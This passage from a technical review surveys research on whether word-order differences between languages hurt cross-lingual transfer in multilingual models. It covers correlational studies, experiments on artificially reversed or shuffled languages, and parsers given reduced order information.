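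They also trained a separate parser for each of the 31 languages, using 4,000 sentences, and tested it on all the others. A language's average distance from the other languages had a correlation of −0.90 with its average score as a source and −0.87 with its average score as a target. These correlations were computed over 31 language averages rather than the 930 individual pairs, and averaging hides much of the variation between pairs.

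The result for English depends heavily on a few distant languages. When recalculated from the best parser's published test scores, the correlation is 0.88 over all thirty targets, but 0.72 without the six most distant ones (Chinese, Arabic, Latin, Korean, Hindi and Japanese). Leaving them out narrows the range of distances, which by itself tends to lower a correlation.

The exceptions suggest that region or language family also matters. Among the 24 closer languages, only Hebrew and Indonesian come from outside Europe, and they have the two lowest scores. Hebrew and Bulgarian are both 0.14 from English, but the parser found the correct head for 55.3% of Hebrew words and 79.4% of Bulgarian words. Latin, the only European language among the six distant ones, scored higher than Chinese and Arabic, although its word order is further from that of English.

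The correlation is weaker for natural language inference. In *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, Dufter and Schütze (2020) fine-tuned mBERT on English and tested it on a set of English sentences translated into 14 other languages. They measured word-order similarity by automatically matching the words of each English sentence with those of its translation and calculating how far the translation kept the English order. This similarity had a correlation of 0.46 with accuracy. Including English raises the correlation to 0.64, but testing an English model on English is not transfer. With only 14 languages, 0.46 is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

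Swahili and Thai account for much of the correlation's weakness. By this measure, both are about as close to English in word order as German is, but mBERT scored 50.4% on Swahili and 55.8% on Thai, compared with 71.1% on German. Without them, the correlation would be 0.80. Dropping exceptions after seeing the results is not a fair test, but it shows how much two languages can change a correlation based on 14. Thai's low score may be due to mBERT's poor representation of Thai words, as in slot filling.

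In *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve (2025) made a much larger comparison, testing tagging and parsing models from 70 source languages on 153 target languages. They calculated a correlation across the source languages for each target, then averaged the results. A target that is hard for every model therefore cannot create a correlation by itself, as it could in the earlier studies.

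They measured syntactic similarity as the share of matching grammatical features in the lang2vec database, which covers word order and other aspects of syntax. The average correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.57 for parsing and 0.37 for tagging. The models used word vectors from mBERT, and for target languages included in its pre-training, the average correlations rose to 0.69 and 0.46.

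The best predictors were different for topic classification. Some topic classifiers used only counts of short character sequences, which carry almost no information about word order. For these, the best predictor was the overlap in three-character sequences between the training and test data, with a correlation of 0.65. For classifiers that used mBERT's vectors, no similarity measure had a correlation above 0.27. Their accuracy depended more on whether mBERT's pre-training data included the languages, averaging 68.3% when it included both and 33.2% when it included neither. Syntactic similarity was thus most useful for parsing, the task that depends most directly on sentence structure.

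Xu, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Difference in Multilingual BERT*, looked for a link between grammar and transfer inside the model. They represented each grammatical relation between two words as the difference between the words' mBERT vectors, then measured how far apart these representations were in different languages. Parsing accuracy dropped more in transfer between languages whose representations were further apart. The team could predict most of the variation in these distances from 116 grammatical features, and word-order features were the most important predictors. Word order could plausibly affect transfer through these representations, but the evidence is correlational.

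### Recent work on generative models

*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) examines whether four generative models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters handle a grammatical feature the same way in different languages. One such feature is number, which determines whether *is* or *are* should follow *the men near the cabinet*.

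For each language, they searched the model's internal state for a single direction that controls the feature. For example, changing the value along this direction from singular to plural should make the model more likely to predict *are* after *the man near the cabinet*. They then used the direction found in one language to make the same kind of change while the model was reading another.

These changes also worked across languages, and they worked better between languages with similar syntax. Boguraev and colleagues made the changes at three positions in each of three constructions: number agreement, pronoun gender, and embedded questions such as *I know what she saw*. Greater typological distance predicted a smaller effect at all nine positions. This distance is the difference between two languages' syntactic features in lang2vec, so again it covers more than word order.

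The evidence that distance matters more in larger models is weak. The effect of distance increased significantly with model size at three of the six positions in the agreement sentences, and at none of the three in the embedded questions. The comparison included only four models, and even the largest was small by current standards, so these results cannot show whether the pattern continues in much larger ones.

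Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, found a similar trend but questioned what it meant. For each of 17 languages, Rahbar trained a probe (a simple classifier that takes a model's internal state as input) to distinguish correct from incorrect subject-verb agreement, then applied it to the other languages. Accuracy fell as syntactic distance grew, with a correlation of −0.66.

However, the probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic did no better than chance even in their own languages. These are four of the five languages that differ most from the rest, so failed probes could produce part of the trend. Without them, the correlation was −0.47, with an uncertainty interval from −0.77 to +0.18. Leaving them out also narrowed the range of distances, so Rahbar could not tell how much of the original correlation came from failed probes.

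Rahbar also tried steering the model by adding the direction found by one language's probe to its internal state while it read another language. This strengthened the model's preference for grammatical sentences more than adding a random direction did. There is no reliable evidence that this advantage depends on distance. Its correlation with distance was −0.22, with a p-value of 0.155 in a test that treats the 17 languages as the independent units. Treating all 272 ordered language pairs as independent gives a p-value of 0.0006, but each language appears in 32 pairs, so one unusual language can affect many of them. The trend in probe transfer passed the stricter, language-level test.

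Boguraev and colleagues' interventions did become less effective with distance, possibly because they chose their directions differently. They trained each direction to change the model's output and used the strongest result from any layer, while Rahbar took directions from a classifier at the middle layer. Boguraev and colleagues' statistical model also allowed for differences between individual languages, so it did not treat every language pair as fully independent.

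The target language's word order seems to matter in translation. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) tested how well two large models, NLLB-200 and Tower+, translate from seven source languages into 52 target languages. They measured how often a language puts the head of a phrase last, as Japanese and Turkish usually do. Translation quality was lower for more head-final target languages, even after they controlled for the amount of online text, script, relatedness and variety of vocabulary.

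This differs from the effect of a mismatch in word order. If a mismatch caused the loss, translating from a head-final language should reduce it, but Hirak and colleagues found no significant interaction between the source's and the target's head-finality. This test was weak because it included only seven source languages. The 364 language pairs behind the main result are also not fully independent, because they share only 52 targets. Still, a penalty for head-final targets would fit the tagging results for mBERT, where subject-object-verb languages seemed to be harder targets whatever the source.

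### Confounds

A confound is another factor that varies with word order and could itself affect transfer. Language family is the most obvious one, because related languages tend to have similar grammar as well as similar words. Blaschke and colleagues found that relatedness was almost as useful as syntactic similarity for choosing a source language for parsing. Picking the most syntactically similar source gave an average LAS 7 points below that of the best available source, while picking the most closely related one gave an average 8 points below it.

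Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, tested whether language family alone could explain transfer. They used existing measurements of how much pre-training on one language helps with another, which is a different kind of transfer from fine-tuning on labelled data. They trained a model to predict these measurements from 387 grammatical and other structural features of 24 languages. Its predictions for languages left out of training had a correlation of 0.705 with the measured values. The predictions were no worse when whole language families were left out, so the model was not simply recognising families it had already seen.

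This does not show that word order was responsible. A model that used only script, family, region and the size of each language's Wikipedia reached 0.62, and with 24 languages the difference from 0.705 was too small to be reliable. The structural features also overlapped so much that the most important ones changed almost completely between test rounds. A single feature, which Harmsen and colleagues chose without using the test languages, reached a correlation of 0.47. A feature could therefore predict transfer well only because it tends to occur with others that matter.

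Region is hard to separate from family because neighbouring languages may share words and grammar even when they are unrelated. Region also affects which languages researchers can study. Most of the subject-verb-object languages in the tagging comparison were European, as were most of the languages close to English in the parsing comparison.

Script affects how a model splits words into tokens and how long the resulting sequences are. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) report in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* that a standard encoding uses one byte for an English letter, two for an Arabic one and three for a Chinese character. The same content can therefore use more of a model's training budget in some languages. They conclude from their survey that performance gaps between languages often shrink once researchers even out such differences in encoding, tokens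 and data. Hirak and colleagues found that a shared script was associated with higher translation scores, even after controlling for language relatedness and the amount of text.

Shared vocabulary can help a model recognise names and related words, but transfer does not require it. Pires and colleagues compared mBERT with an English-only BERT on named entity recognition. The English-only model scored close to zero when the languages used different scripts. mBERT's score changed little with vocabulary overlap and was still between 40% and 70% for language pairs with almost no overlap. However, Boguraev and colleagues found that token overlap and the share of related words both correlated with typological similarity, and they did not have enough data to separate their effects.

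Blaschke and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of labelled source-language sentences and transfer. By contrast, *Model-Based Ranking of Source Languages for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) reports that an earlier tool for choosing source languages relied mainly on dataset size and variety of vocabulary when the task was tagging. Blaschke and colleagues suggest that such disagreements come from differences in the languages studied and in the experiments, since some earlier work added target-language data to the training set.

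Pre-training data can matter more than syntax for some tasks. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) found that accuracy on tasks about the meanings of words in context correlated strongly with the amount of target-language text in pre-training, and more weakly and less consistently with syntactic similarity. Boguraev and colleagues could estimate the amount of data per language for only one model. In that model, the amount had little clear connection with how well their interventions transferred, but the comparison covered at most 13 languages. Accounting for data can also change which source language looks best. In Harmsen and colleagues' study, English had the highest average transfer score, but Marathi and Filipino ranked higher after an adjustment for resources, script and relatedness.

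Poor word alignment is a particular problem for the older parsers that relied on aligned word vectors. For Chinese and Japanese, the alignment was so poor that Ahmad and colleagues removed the words and used only word classes. This raised the scores by about 5 and 10 points, but lowered scores for other languages by 2 to 5 points. Chinese and Japanese are among the six languages furthest from English in word order, so poor alignment would have exaggerated the effect of distance. But even without vocabulary, the best parser found the correct head for only 28.2% of Japanese words, so poor alignment cannot explain that low score.

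Alignment errors can also distort the measure of word order. Dufter and Schütze used automatic alignment to compare each translation's word order with that of the English. If the program matches the wrong words, a translation can seem to have a different order when it does not. Statistical controls can reduce some of these problems, but the confounds overlap so much in real languages that researchers also alter one property of a language at a time.

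## Experiments with artificially altered languages

An altered language is a natural language changed in only one respect, such as English with every sentence reversed. If a model transfers well from English to an exact copy of English but badly to a reversed copy, the reversal must be the cause, because the two copies share the same language family, region and subject matter.

Researchers can alter the unlabelled text for pre-training, the labelled text for fine-tuning or the test sentences, and they can alter one language or both. The main studies made different choices, which explains much of their apparent disagreement. Several use Fake-English, a copy of English in which new symbols replace all the characters or tokens, to separate word order from vocabulary. It keeps English grammar and word order but shares no words with any other language.

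### Shuffling both languages

In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) pre-trained each version of BERT on two languages, Fake-English and either Spanish, Hindi or Russian. In each sentence, they swapped a share of all possible pairs of word pieces (the words or parts of words that BERT processes as units). They did this in both languages but only in pre-training, so the labelled sentences and the test sentences kept their normal order.

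| Target language | Inference accuracy: no swaps | 25% of pairs | All pairs | Entity F1: no swaps | 25% of pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 70.9 | 68.9 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 42.3 | 39.4 |
| Hindi | 59.6 | 51.4 | 43.1 | 62.9 | 24.8 | 2.9 |
| Russian | 65.7 | 63.6 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 23.6 | 16.3 |

Even the models pre-trained on fully scrambled text transferred some ability in natural language inference, as they scored above the 33% or so expected from guessing. Scrambling hurt named entity recognition far more, and in Hindi it almost failed completely. That task requires finding where a name starts and ends, which probably depends more on neighbouring words than judging a whole sentence does.

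K and colleagues describe scrambling both languages as a test of similarity in word order, but scrambling does not make the languages less similar in order, because neither then has any order to compare. The drop in transfer performance shows that a model needs ordered text to learn representations that transfer well, but not that a difference in order between two languages harms transfer. Some of the drop may also come from switching to normal sentences after pre-training on scrambled ones.

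In another experiment, they replaced the target text with random words drawn at their natural frequencies. The score on Hindi inference fell to 36.3%, compared with 43.1% for the scrambled sentences. A scrambled sentence still contains words that belong together, and that seems to help a little.

### Reversing one language

Dufter and Schütze altered only one of the two languages. They trained a very small BERT on an easy-to-read English New Testament and a Fake-English copy of it. They measured how often the model's vectors matched a sentence or word with its counterpart in the other language, and averaged the results into a score between 0 and 1. The score was 0.70 when the copy kept English word order and 0.01 when the word order was reversed. The model predicted hidden words about as well in both cases, so with the reversed copy it had learned both languages but not connected them.

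Part of this score comes from single words, which the team gave to the model one at a time. In the model's first layer, 88% of words matched their Fake-English copies when Fake-English had normal word order, and 1% did when the order was reversed. A single word has no order, so the model failed because it had never learned which words were equivalent, not because it misread reversed sentences at test time.

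Dufter and Schütze suggest that position encodings are the reason. In an ordinary copy, a word and its equivalent stand at the same position, so the position vectors, which both languages share, help to link them. In a reversed copy, the first word corresponds to the last, whose position changes with the length of the sentence. Giving each language its own position vectors lowered the score to 0.30 even without reversal, which supports this explanation. They propose relative encodings as a possible remedy, because one step to the right in one language would then always correspond to one step to the left in the other.

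The effect was smaller but still clear with a full-sized BERT and real languages. When the team pre-trained the model on English, German and Hindi with the German word order reversed, inference accuracy for German fell from 57% to 41%. Accuracy stayed at 75% for English and rose from 45% to 46% for Hindi.

### Four changes in four languages

*When is BERT Multilingual?* (Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan, 2021) reports the largest set of comparisons. It pairs English, French, Hindi and Arabic each with four altered copies of itself. The first copy reverses every sentence, and the second shuffles the tokens within each sentence. The third imitates a real language by rearranging the words that depend on nouns and verbs, giving English a French order and the other three an English order. The fourth keeps the word order but uses a new script, as Fake-English does.

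For each pair, they calculated three scores on the same altered test sentences:

- The zero-shot score is for a model pre-trained on both the original and the altered language, then fine-tuned on labels in the original only.
- The upper bound is for the same pre-trained model fine-tuned on labels in the altered language.
- The lower bound is for a model that sees only the original language in both pre-training and fine-tuning.

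The gap between the zero-shot score and the upper bound is the performance lost by having labels only in the original language. If the zero-shot score is no better than the lower bound, pre-training on the altered text has not helped. The table gives averages over the four languages, in points.

| Change | Tagging: zero-shot score | Tagging: gap to upper bound | Tagging: lower bound's gap | Entity recognition: gap | Inference: gap |
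|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 64.2 | −30.2 | −36.2 | −49.1 | −10.2 |
| Random order | 73.6 | −11.2 | −25.2 | −26.3 | −3.6 |
| Realistic reordering | 89.4 | −4.4 | −7.6 | −14.6 | −0.9 |
| New script | 95.4 | −0.4 | −95.0 | −1.9 | −1.0 |

A model that has never seen the new script cannot tag it at all, but pre-training on both scripts removes nearly the whole gap. When the word order is reversed instead, pre-training removes only 6 points of the 36-point gap, even though the reversed language contains exactly the same words as the original.

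The results for reversal varied widely between languages around the average. The tagging gap was 0.7 points in English, 22.7 in French, 23.0 in Arabic and 74.5 in Hindi. Pre-training on reversed text removed almost all of a 24-point loss in English but almost none of the loss in the other three languages. The English model still lost 44.5 points in entity recognition, so it was not immune to reversal in every task.

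The labels may account for some of the drop in entity recognition performance. Datasets for this task usually label the first word of a name differently from the rest, and Deshpande and colleagues moved each label along with its word. In a reversed sentence, the "first word" label therefore comes at the end of the name, but a model fine-tuned on normal sentences would have learned to predict it at the start.

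Reversal does more damage than random order, and the invented two-cue calculation suggests why. A model that always follows the source's convention is right 5% of the time in a fully reversed language, but 50% of the time when the order is random. Reversed text has consistent patterns that mislead the model, which random text lacks. Random order also makes tagging harder for a model with the right labels, so its upper bound is about 85, compared with 94 for reversal. The gap is smaller for random order partly because of this lower upper bound and partly because the zero-shot score is higher. English tagging is an exception, with a larger gap for random order than for reversal.

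### New words and a new order together

When Deshpande and colleagues changed English in two ways at once, the losses were much larger than the sum of the losses from each change alone. Each cell below gives the gap to the upper bound, first with the original words and then with a new script.

| Order of the altered English | Tagging | Entity recognition | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | none / −0.5 | none / −2.3 | none / −2.1 |
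| Realistic reordering | −0.9 / −2.0 | −7.8 / −14.2 | −1.8 / −5.7 |
| Reversal | −0.7 / −42.7 | −44.5 / −51.5 | −3.4 / −19.2 |
| Random order | −11.9 / −59.0 | −28.5 / −46.3 | −5.0 / −27.7 |

Reversed English in a new script lost 42.7 points in tagging, compared with the 1.2 points expected if the effects of reversal and the new script added up. With random word order, the new script lowered the score by an extra 47 points.

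A model can connect two languages through words they share or through words that appear in similar contexts and positions. If it loses one of these, it can still use the other. Deshpande and colleagues measured how often a word's nearest neighbour in the other language was its true equivalent. The rate was 90% with a new script alone and 57% when they added realistic reordering, but only 0.16% with reversal and 0.01% with random order.

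Across six versions of the new-script copy, this alignment of word vectors had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the inference results. Six versions is a small sample, and the correlation does not show that alignment causes transfer. Good alignment also does not seem strictly necessary, since one version with 12% alignment had the same inference gap as the version with 57% and did slightly better at tagging.

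Word-order differences between real languages resemble the realistic reordering more than the reversal. K and colleagues found that replacing English with Fake-English lowered inference accuracy by only 1.4 points for Spanish and 0.5 for Hindi. English and Hindi already share few word pieces, so there was little overlap to remove.

Later experiments show that sharing a word order is not always enough for transfer. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) reports no significant transfer when models were trained on equal amounts of text in English and in a clone of English with identical word order but a separate vocabulary.

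Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, studied a shortcut in which a model makes the verb agree with the nearest noun instead of with its subject. The two rules differ in "dogs on the donkey play", where the subject is *dogs* but the nearest noun is *donkey*. In most sentences the nearest noun is the subject, so a model could learn either rule. The team trained small generative models on a first language that included sentences where the rules differ, then on English text with such sentences removed. They tested whether these models followed the correct rule in English, and compared them with models that had seen no such sentences in either stage.

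Seeing these sentences raised accuracy by 5.5 points when the first language was also English, compared with 1.7 for German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese. When the two stages shared no tokens, the English-to-English gain fell to 0.8 points, but 1,000 shared tokens were enough to raise it to 5.8. Even the best of these models were not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The team also froze most of the network in the second stage, which may have made transfer harder.

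In contrast to these results, Deshpande and colleagues found nearly perfect transfer to a new script. Their models saw both languages throughout pre-training, and the altered text had the same sentences as the original. When they drew the altered text from web pages instead of Wikipedia, the average gap in entity recognition grew from 1.9 to 22.0 points. Shared words may therefore matter more when the two sets of text have less else in common. According to *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026), Kallini and colleagues found in 2025 that any shared vocabulary was better than none for inference and question answering, even false friends, which look the same in two languages but have different meanings.

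### Constituent order and the grouping of words

The realistic reordering changed many grammatical relations at once. Chai, Liang and Duan (2022) changed one at a time in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual Masked Language Models*. They pre-trained models on English and one target language with separate vocabularies, and altered only the English, in both pre-training and fine-tuning.

Each alteration put objects before verbs, turned prepositions into postpositions ("India in"), or put adjectives after nouns. The paper once swaps the labels for the first change and calls English an object-verb language, but the rule it gives moves the object before the verb.

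Each change moved inference accuracy by about 1 point or less for all six target languages. The largest difference was a gain of 1.1 points for Thai when English adjectives followed their nouns, as Thai adjectives do. Putting objects before verbs raised accuracy by 0.8 points for Turkish, which has that order, but also by 0.7 points for Spanish, which puts objects after verbs, so some of these differences are probably noise.

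In seven of the 18 results, the change made English more like the target, and accuracy rose by 0.5 points on average. In the other eleven, the change made English less like the target, but accuracy still rose by an average of 0.2 points. Matching the target's word order therefore gave an advantage of less than half a point in inference.

The advantage was larger in sentence retrieval, where the model finds a sentence's translation by comparing vectors, without any fine-tuning. Changes towards the target's order raised accuracy by 1.1 points on average, and changes away from it lowered accuracy by 3.9. Individual results vary a lot. For example, moving adjectives after nouns lowered accuracy for Spanish by 5.4 points, even though Spanish usually has that order. Chai and colleagues warn that retrieval scores are unstable without task training.

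These changes were also very small. Of all word pairs within sentences, moving the object reversed 3.0%, using postpositions reversed 4.3%, and moving adjectives reversed only 0.5%. The team describes swapping two parts of a phrase only if the phrase had no others. This procedure would change "small villages" but not "a small village", which also has a determiner. The results show that a few local changes do little harm to inference, but they are little evidence of what happens with a language that consistently follows a different order.

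Chai and colleagues then made much larger changes to English word order. In one version, they shuffled the parts of every constituent but kept each constituent together. A constituent is a group of words that works as a unit, such as "a small village", and may contain smaller constituents. "Mandyakoppalu is a small village in India" could become "is in India village a small Mandyakoppalu". In another version, they shuffled all the words freely. Both versions reversed the order of about half of all word pairs, so they differed mainly in whether the words of a constituent stayed together.

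| English used in training | English | Spanish | Russian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 83.97% | 78.11% | 73.90% | 69.46% |
| Constituents shuffled | 81.88% | 76.42% | 71.25% | 70.18% |
| Words shuffled | 70.45% | 39.84% | 35.14% | 39.16% |
| Normal, but no pre-training | 56.67% | 34.27% | 35.20% | 34.44% |

The scores are for inference, and those for English come from the model paired with Spanish. Shuffling constituents lowered the score for Spanish by 1.7 points and for Russian by 2.7, but raised it for Hindi by 0.7. This pattern would be expected if English word order is useful for similar languages and misleading for a different one, which is how Chai and colleagues interpret it. However, the gain for Hindi is weak evidence, because it is barely larger than the gain for Spanish when English objects were put first, a change that made English less like Spanish.

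Shuffling words lowered accuracy by 13.5 points in English and by 38.3 points in Spanish, where it fell nearly to the level of guessing. A model can judge many English sentence pairs from the words alone, but it could not connect those words to Spanish ones. Chai and colleagues conclude that transfer depends mainly on composition, the way words combine into larger groups, and that the order of the groups contributes little.

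The second part of this conclusion is too strong for retrieval, where shuffling constituents lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 68.3% for Spanish and from 78.1% to 49.4% for Russian. The first part has another possible explanation. Free shuffling separates words that belong together grammatically, but also words that were just close to each other. A model could learn word meanings from nearby words without recognising any constituents.

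The team also removed some of the groups before shuffling, so that their parts could mix more freely. With 75% of the groups removed, inference accuracy in Spanish was still 74.2%, and it collapsed only when they removed the rest. Loose grouping therefore seems to be enough for inference, which is consistent with either explanation.

### Models that can adapt

A model may fail in zero-shot transfer because it was never trained on the new word order. *Oolong* (Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou, 2022) both fine-tuned and tested RoBERTa on altered versions of GLUE, a collection of nine English tasks. RoBERTa is an improved version of BERT and had been pre-trained on normal English. Because the model was fine-tuned on labelled examples in the altered language, this experiment measures adaptation and not zero-shot transfer.

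On the largest inference task, RoBERTa scored 88% on normal English, 86% with French or Japanese word order, 85% with reversed sentences and 82% with random word order. Shuffling the model's word vectors instead, so that every token received another token's vector, lowered the score to 34%. Further pre-training on 15 million tokens of the altered text raised this to 72%, still below the score for random word order. Two other models, including the multilingual XLM-R, gave similar results.

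Judging whether a sentence is grammatical was the exception. The model's score on this task, a correlation where 0 means guessing, fell from 0.58 to 0.16 with French word order and to 0.01 with reversed word order. Further pre-training raised these scores to 0.45 and 0.35, so adaptation was incomplete where the task itself depended on word order.

Recent generative models can sometimes adapt from a prompt alone. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tested translation between constructed languages. The source language always had subject-verb-object order, while the target had subject-verb-object, subject-object-verb or object-verb-subject order. The target's word order had a negligible effect, even though fewer than 1% of the world's languages have object-verb-subject order. Verb agreement mattered more, and translation was hardest from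 a language without it into one with it.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What the team altered | Stages with altered text | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| K and colleagues | Both languages | Pre-training | Separate |
| Dufter and Schütze | One language | Pre-training | Separate |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Target language | Pre-training and test | Shared, or separate with a new script |
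| Chai and colleagues | Source language | Pre-training and fine-tuning | Separate |
| Wu and colleagues | The only language | Fine-tuning and test, sometimes also pre-training | Shared, or scrambled |

The difference between altering one language and altering both is clearest for Spanish inference. Accuracy fell by 8 points when K and colleagues scrambled both languages in pre-training, and by 38 when Chai and colleagues scrambled only English. The experiments also differ in the amount of text and the method of shuffling, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that a mismatch between an ordered and an unordered language can do more harm than a lack of order in both. Two scrambled languages may be similar enough for a model to match words by the other words that appear with them.

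The size of the change also matters. Chai and colleagues' single swaps affected less than 5% of word pairs, whereas a reversal affects all of them. Teams can therefore accurately report either that word order has little effect on transfer or that it destroys it, depending on how much they changed.

Reordering did so little harm in Wu and colleagues' experiments because their model retained what it had learned about every word and received labelled examples in the new order. Dufter and Schütze's model had neither advantage.

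How much word order seems to matter can depend on the task tested. With realistic reordering, Deshpande and colleagues' models lost 0.9 points in inference but 14.6 in entity recognition. Chai and colleagues found small effects, but they tested only inference and retrieval. Their results may not apply to tagging or parsing, where comparisons of real languages show the strongest link between word order and transfer.

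Some experiments that change word order can also break up words. K and colleagues swapped word pieces, and Deshpande and colleagues reversed or shuffled tokens, which can also be parts of words. A word's ending may therefore end up elsewhere in the sentence. In *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) compared moving word pieces with moving whole words and found that moving pieces made text harder to predict. The difference was largest for languages such as Finnish and Czech, whose words tend to split into more pieces.

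### Which word orders a model can learn

Mayer Martins and colleagues wanted to know which word orders are easy for a model to learn. They altered ten European languages to different degrees, always keeping words whole. To control the degree of change, they used the Mallows model, which gives each possible arrangement π of a sentence the probability

P(π) = exp(−θ · d(π, π₀)) / Z(θ)

Here π₀ is the original order, and d is the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one arrangement into the other. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. θ controls how close the new order tends to be to the original. A large positive value keeps sentences nearly intact, zero makes all arrangements equally likely, and a large negative value makes complete reversal the most likely outcome.

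The example sentence, "the robot paints the cat", has 120 arrangements if the two instances of *the* count separately. At θ = 1, the original order has a probability of 19.9%. The arrangement "robot the paints cat the" is two swaps away and has a probability of 2.7%. A complete reversal takes ten swaps and has a probability of about 0.001%. At θ = −7, the probability of the reversal rises to 99.6%.

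The team drew one arrangement for each sentence length and applied it to every sentence of that length. For example, all five-word sentences in a language follow the same rule, which a model could in principle learn. For each language and value of θ, they trained small generative models from scratch on 650,000 sentences and tested them on new sentences altered in the same way. They measured surprisal, the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

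In all ten languages, surprisal was highest around θ = 0, where the order is most irregular. Reversing the order hardly raised it. Languages with relatively free word order, such as Czech and Finnish, were no more robust as a group than those with fixed order, such as English and French. Vocabulary statistics, including word length and the share of the text made up by the most common words, predicted the differences between languages much better.

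Other recent studies broadly agree. *Anything Goes?* (2025) reports that natural word order was easier to predict than all the shuffled versions in every language tested except Italian, and that shuffling words only within a small window did less harm. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on altered English. Perplexity, another measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 1.1% higher for reversed than for normal English in GPT-2, but 0.5% lower in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

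Jia and colleagues found that the penalty for a fixed shuffling rule fell from 21.8% in the smallest Qwen model to 17.0% in the largest, while the penalty for random shuffling rose from 33.6% to 39.3%. A larger model can get better at learning a complicated rule, but no model can predict a truly random order.

None of these results measures transfer, because each model is trained and tested on the same word order. A reversed language is easy to learn because it is as regular as the original. But transfer requires a model to apply what it learned from one order to another, and a regular but opposite order can make this harder than an irregular one does. In Deshpande and colleagues' experiment, a model pre-trained on both normal and reversed Hindi scored 93.5 in tagging reversed Hindi after fine-tuning on reversed labelled sentences, but only 19.0 after fine-tuning on normal ones.

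## Experiments that give the model less information about order

Researchers have also used real languages instead of altered ones and limited how much word order the model can encode. If the shortcut account is right, an English-trained model that encodes less word order should do better on Hindi, but no better or even worse on languages with English-like word order.

### Distance without direction

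Ahmad and colleagues tested this for dependency parsing. Their parser's encoder gives each word a vector that reflects its context, and its decoder uses these vectors to choose each word's head. They built an order-sensitive and an order-reduced version of each part. The order-sensitive encoder is a bidirectional LSTM, and the order-reduced one is the Transformer with unsigned distances. The order-sensitive decoder builds the tree from the root down and tracks its steps with a recurrent network. The order-reduced decoder scores every possible pair of head and modifier and then picks the best tree, without using positions.

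The Transformer computes the vector zᵢ for word i in three steps:

eᵢⱼ = xᵢQ (xⱼK + aᵢⱼ)ᵀ / √d

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (xⱼV + bᵢⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the incoming vector for word i, Q, K and V are learned weights, and αᵢⱼ is the share of attention that word i gives to word j. Position enters only through the learned vectors aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ, which the model looks up by the number

min(|j − i|, 10)

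A word two places to the left gets the same position vector as a word two places to the right. Because of the limit of 10, all words ten or more places away also share a vector. The model learns 11 vectors of each kind, for distances 0 to 10, whereas a signed version would need 21.

The parser with both order-reduced parts had an average UAS of 64.06 over all 31 languages, including English, compared with 62.37 for the parser with both order-sensitive parts. Without English, the averages are 63.2 and 61.4. Results vary much more between languages than these averages show.

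| Language | Distance from English | Order-reduced UAS | Order-sensitive UAS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.00 | 90.35 | 91.82 | −1.47 |
| Norwegian | 0.06 | 80.80 | 81.75 | −0.95 |
| Swedish | 0.07 | 80.98 | 82.57 | −1.59 |
| French | 0.09 | 77.87 | 75.46 | +2.41 |
| Danish | 0.10 | 76.64 | 78.22 | −1.58 |
| Arabic | 0.26 | 38.12 | 32.85 | +5.27 |
| Korean | 0.33 | 34.48 | 33.11 | +1.37 |
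| Hindi | 0.40 | 35.50 | 25.91 | +9.59 |
| Japanese | 0.49 | 28.18 | 15.16 | +13.02 |

The order-sensitive parser leads by an average of 1.4 points on Norwegian, Swedish and Danish, and trails by an average of 8.0 on Korean, Hindi and Japanese. The shortcut account predicts this reversal, which would be hard to explain if one parser were simply better. The six languages furthest from English account for about two thirds of the order-reduced parser's total advantage across the 30 target languages. On the other 24, it leads by an average of 0.8 points.

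French seems not to fit the pattern, since it is as close to English as Danish is, but this is due to the decoder. When the team combined the LSTM encoder with the order-reduced decoder, the parser scored 78.35 on French, slightly above the fully order-reduced parser.

Even the best of these parsers transfers poorly to distant languages. A parser trained on Hindi labels scored 95.6 on Hindi, about 70 points more than the order-sensitive parser trained on English. Using less order information raised the English-trained parser's score by about 10 points.

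The results for single relations are mostly similar. For the link between an adposition and its noun, the models performed about equally on languages with prepositions, but those given less information about order did better on languages with postpositions. Adjectives and auxiliary verbs followed the same pattern. Objects were less regular, perhaps because unsigned distances still carry some information about position. In a three-word sentence, the middle word is at distance 1 from both other words, while a word at either end is at distance 1 from one and distance 2 from the other. A model trained on English can therefore still learn that verbs tend to come in the middle.

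Every version scored about 40 on adjacent pairs in which the head comes first and about 80 on those in which the modifier comes first. The order-reduced parser did better on languages with many head-first pairs, but it had the same large gap. Sensitivity to direction therefore cannot be the whole cause of the gap, and some head-first relations may simply be harder.

### How much of the gain comes from hiding direction

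Ahmad and colleagues also compared five encoders, each paired with the same order-reduced decoder. They used the training portions of the treebanks for this test, so the scores differ slightly from those above.

| Encoder | Average UAS |
|---|---|
| Transformer, distance without direction | 64.57 |
| Transformer, distance with direction | 63.93 |
| LSTM | 63.25 |
| Transformer, absolute positions | 61.76 |
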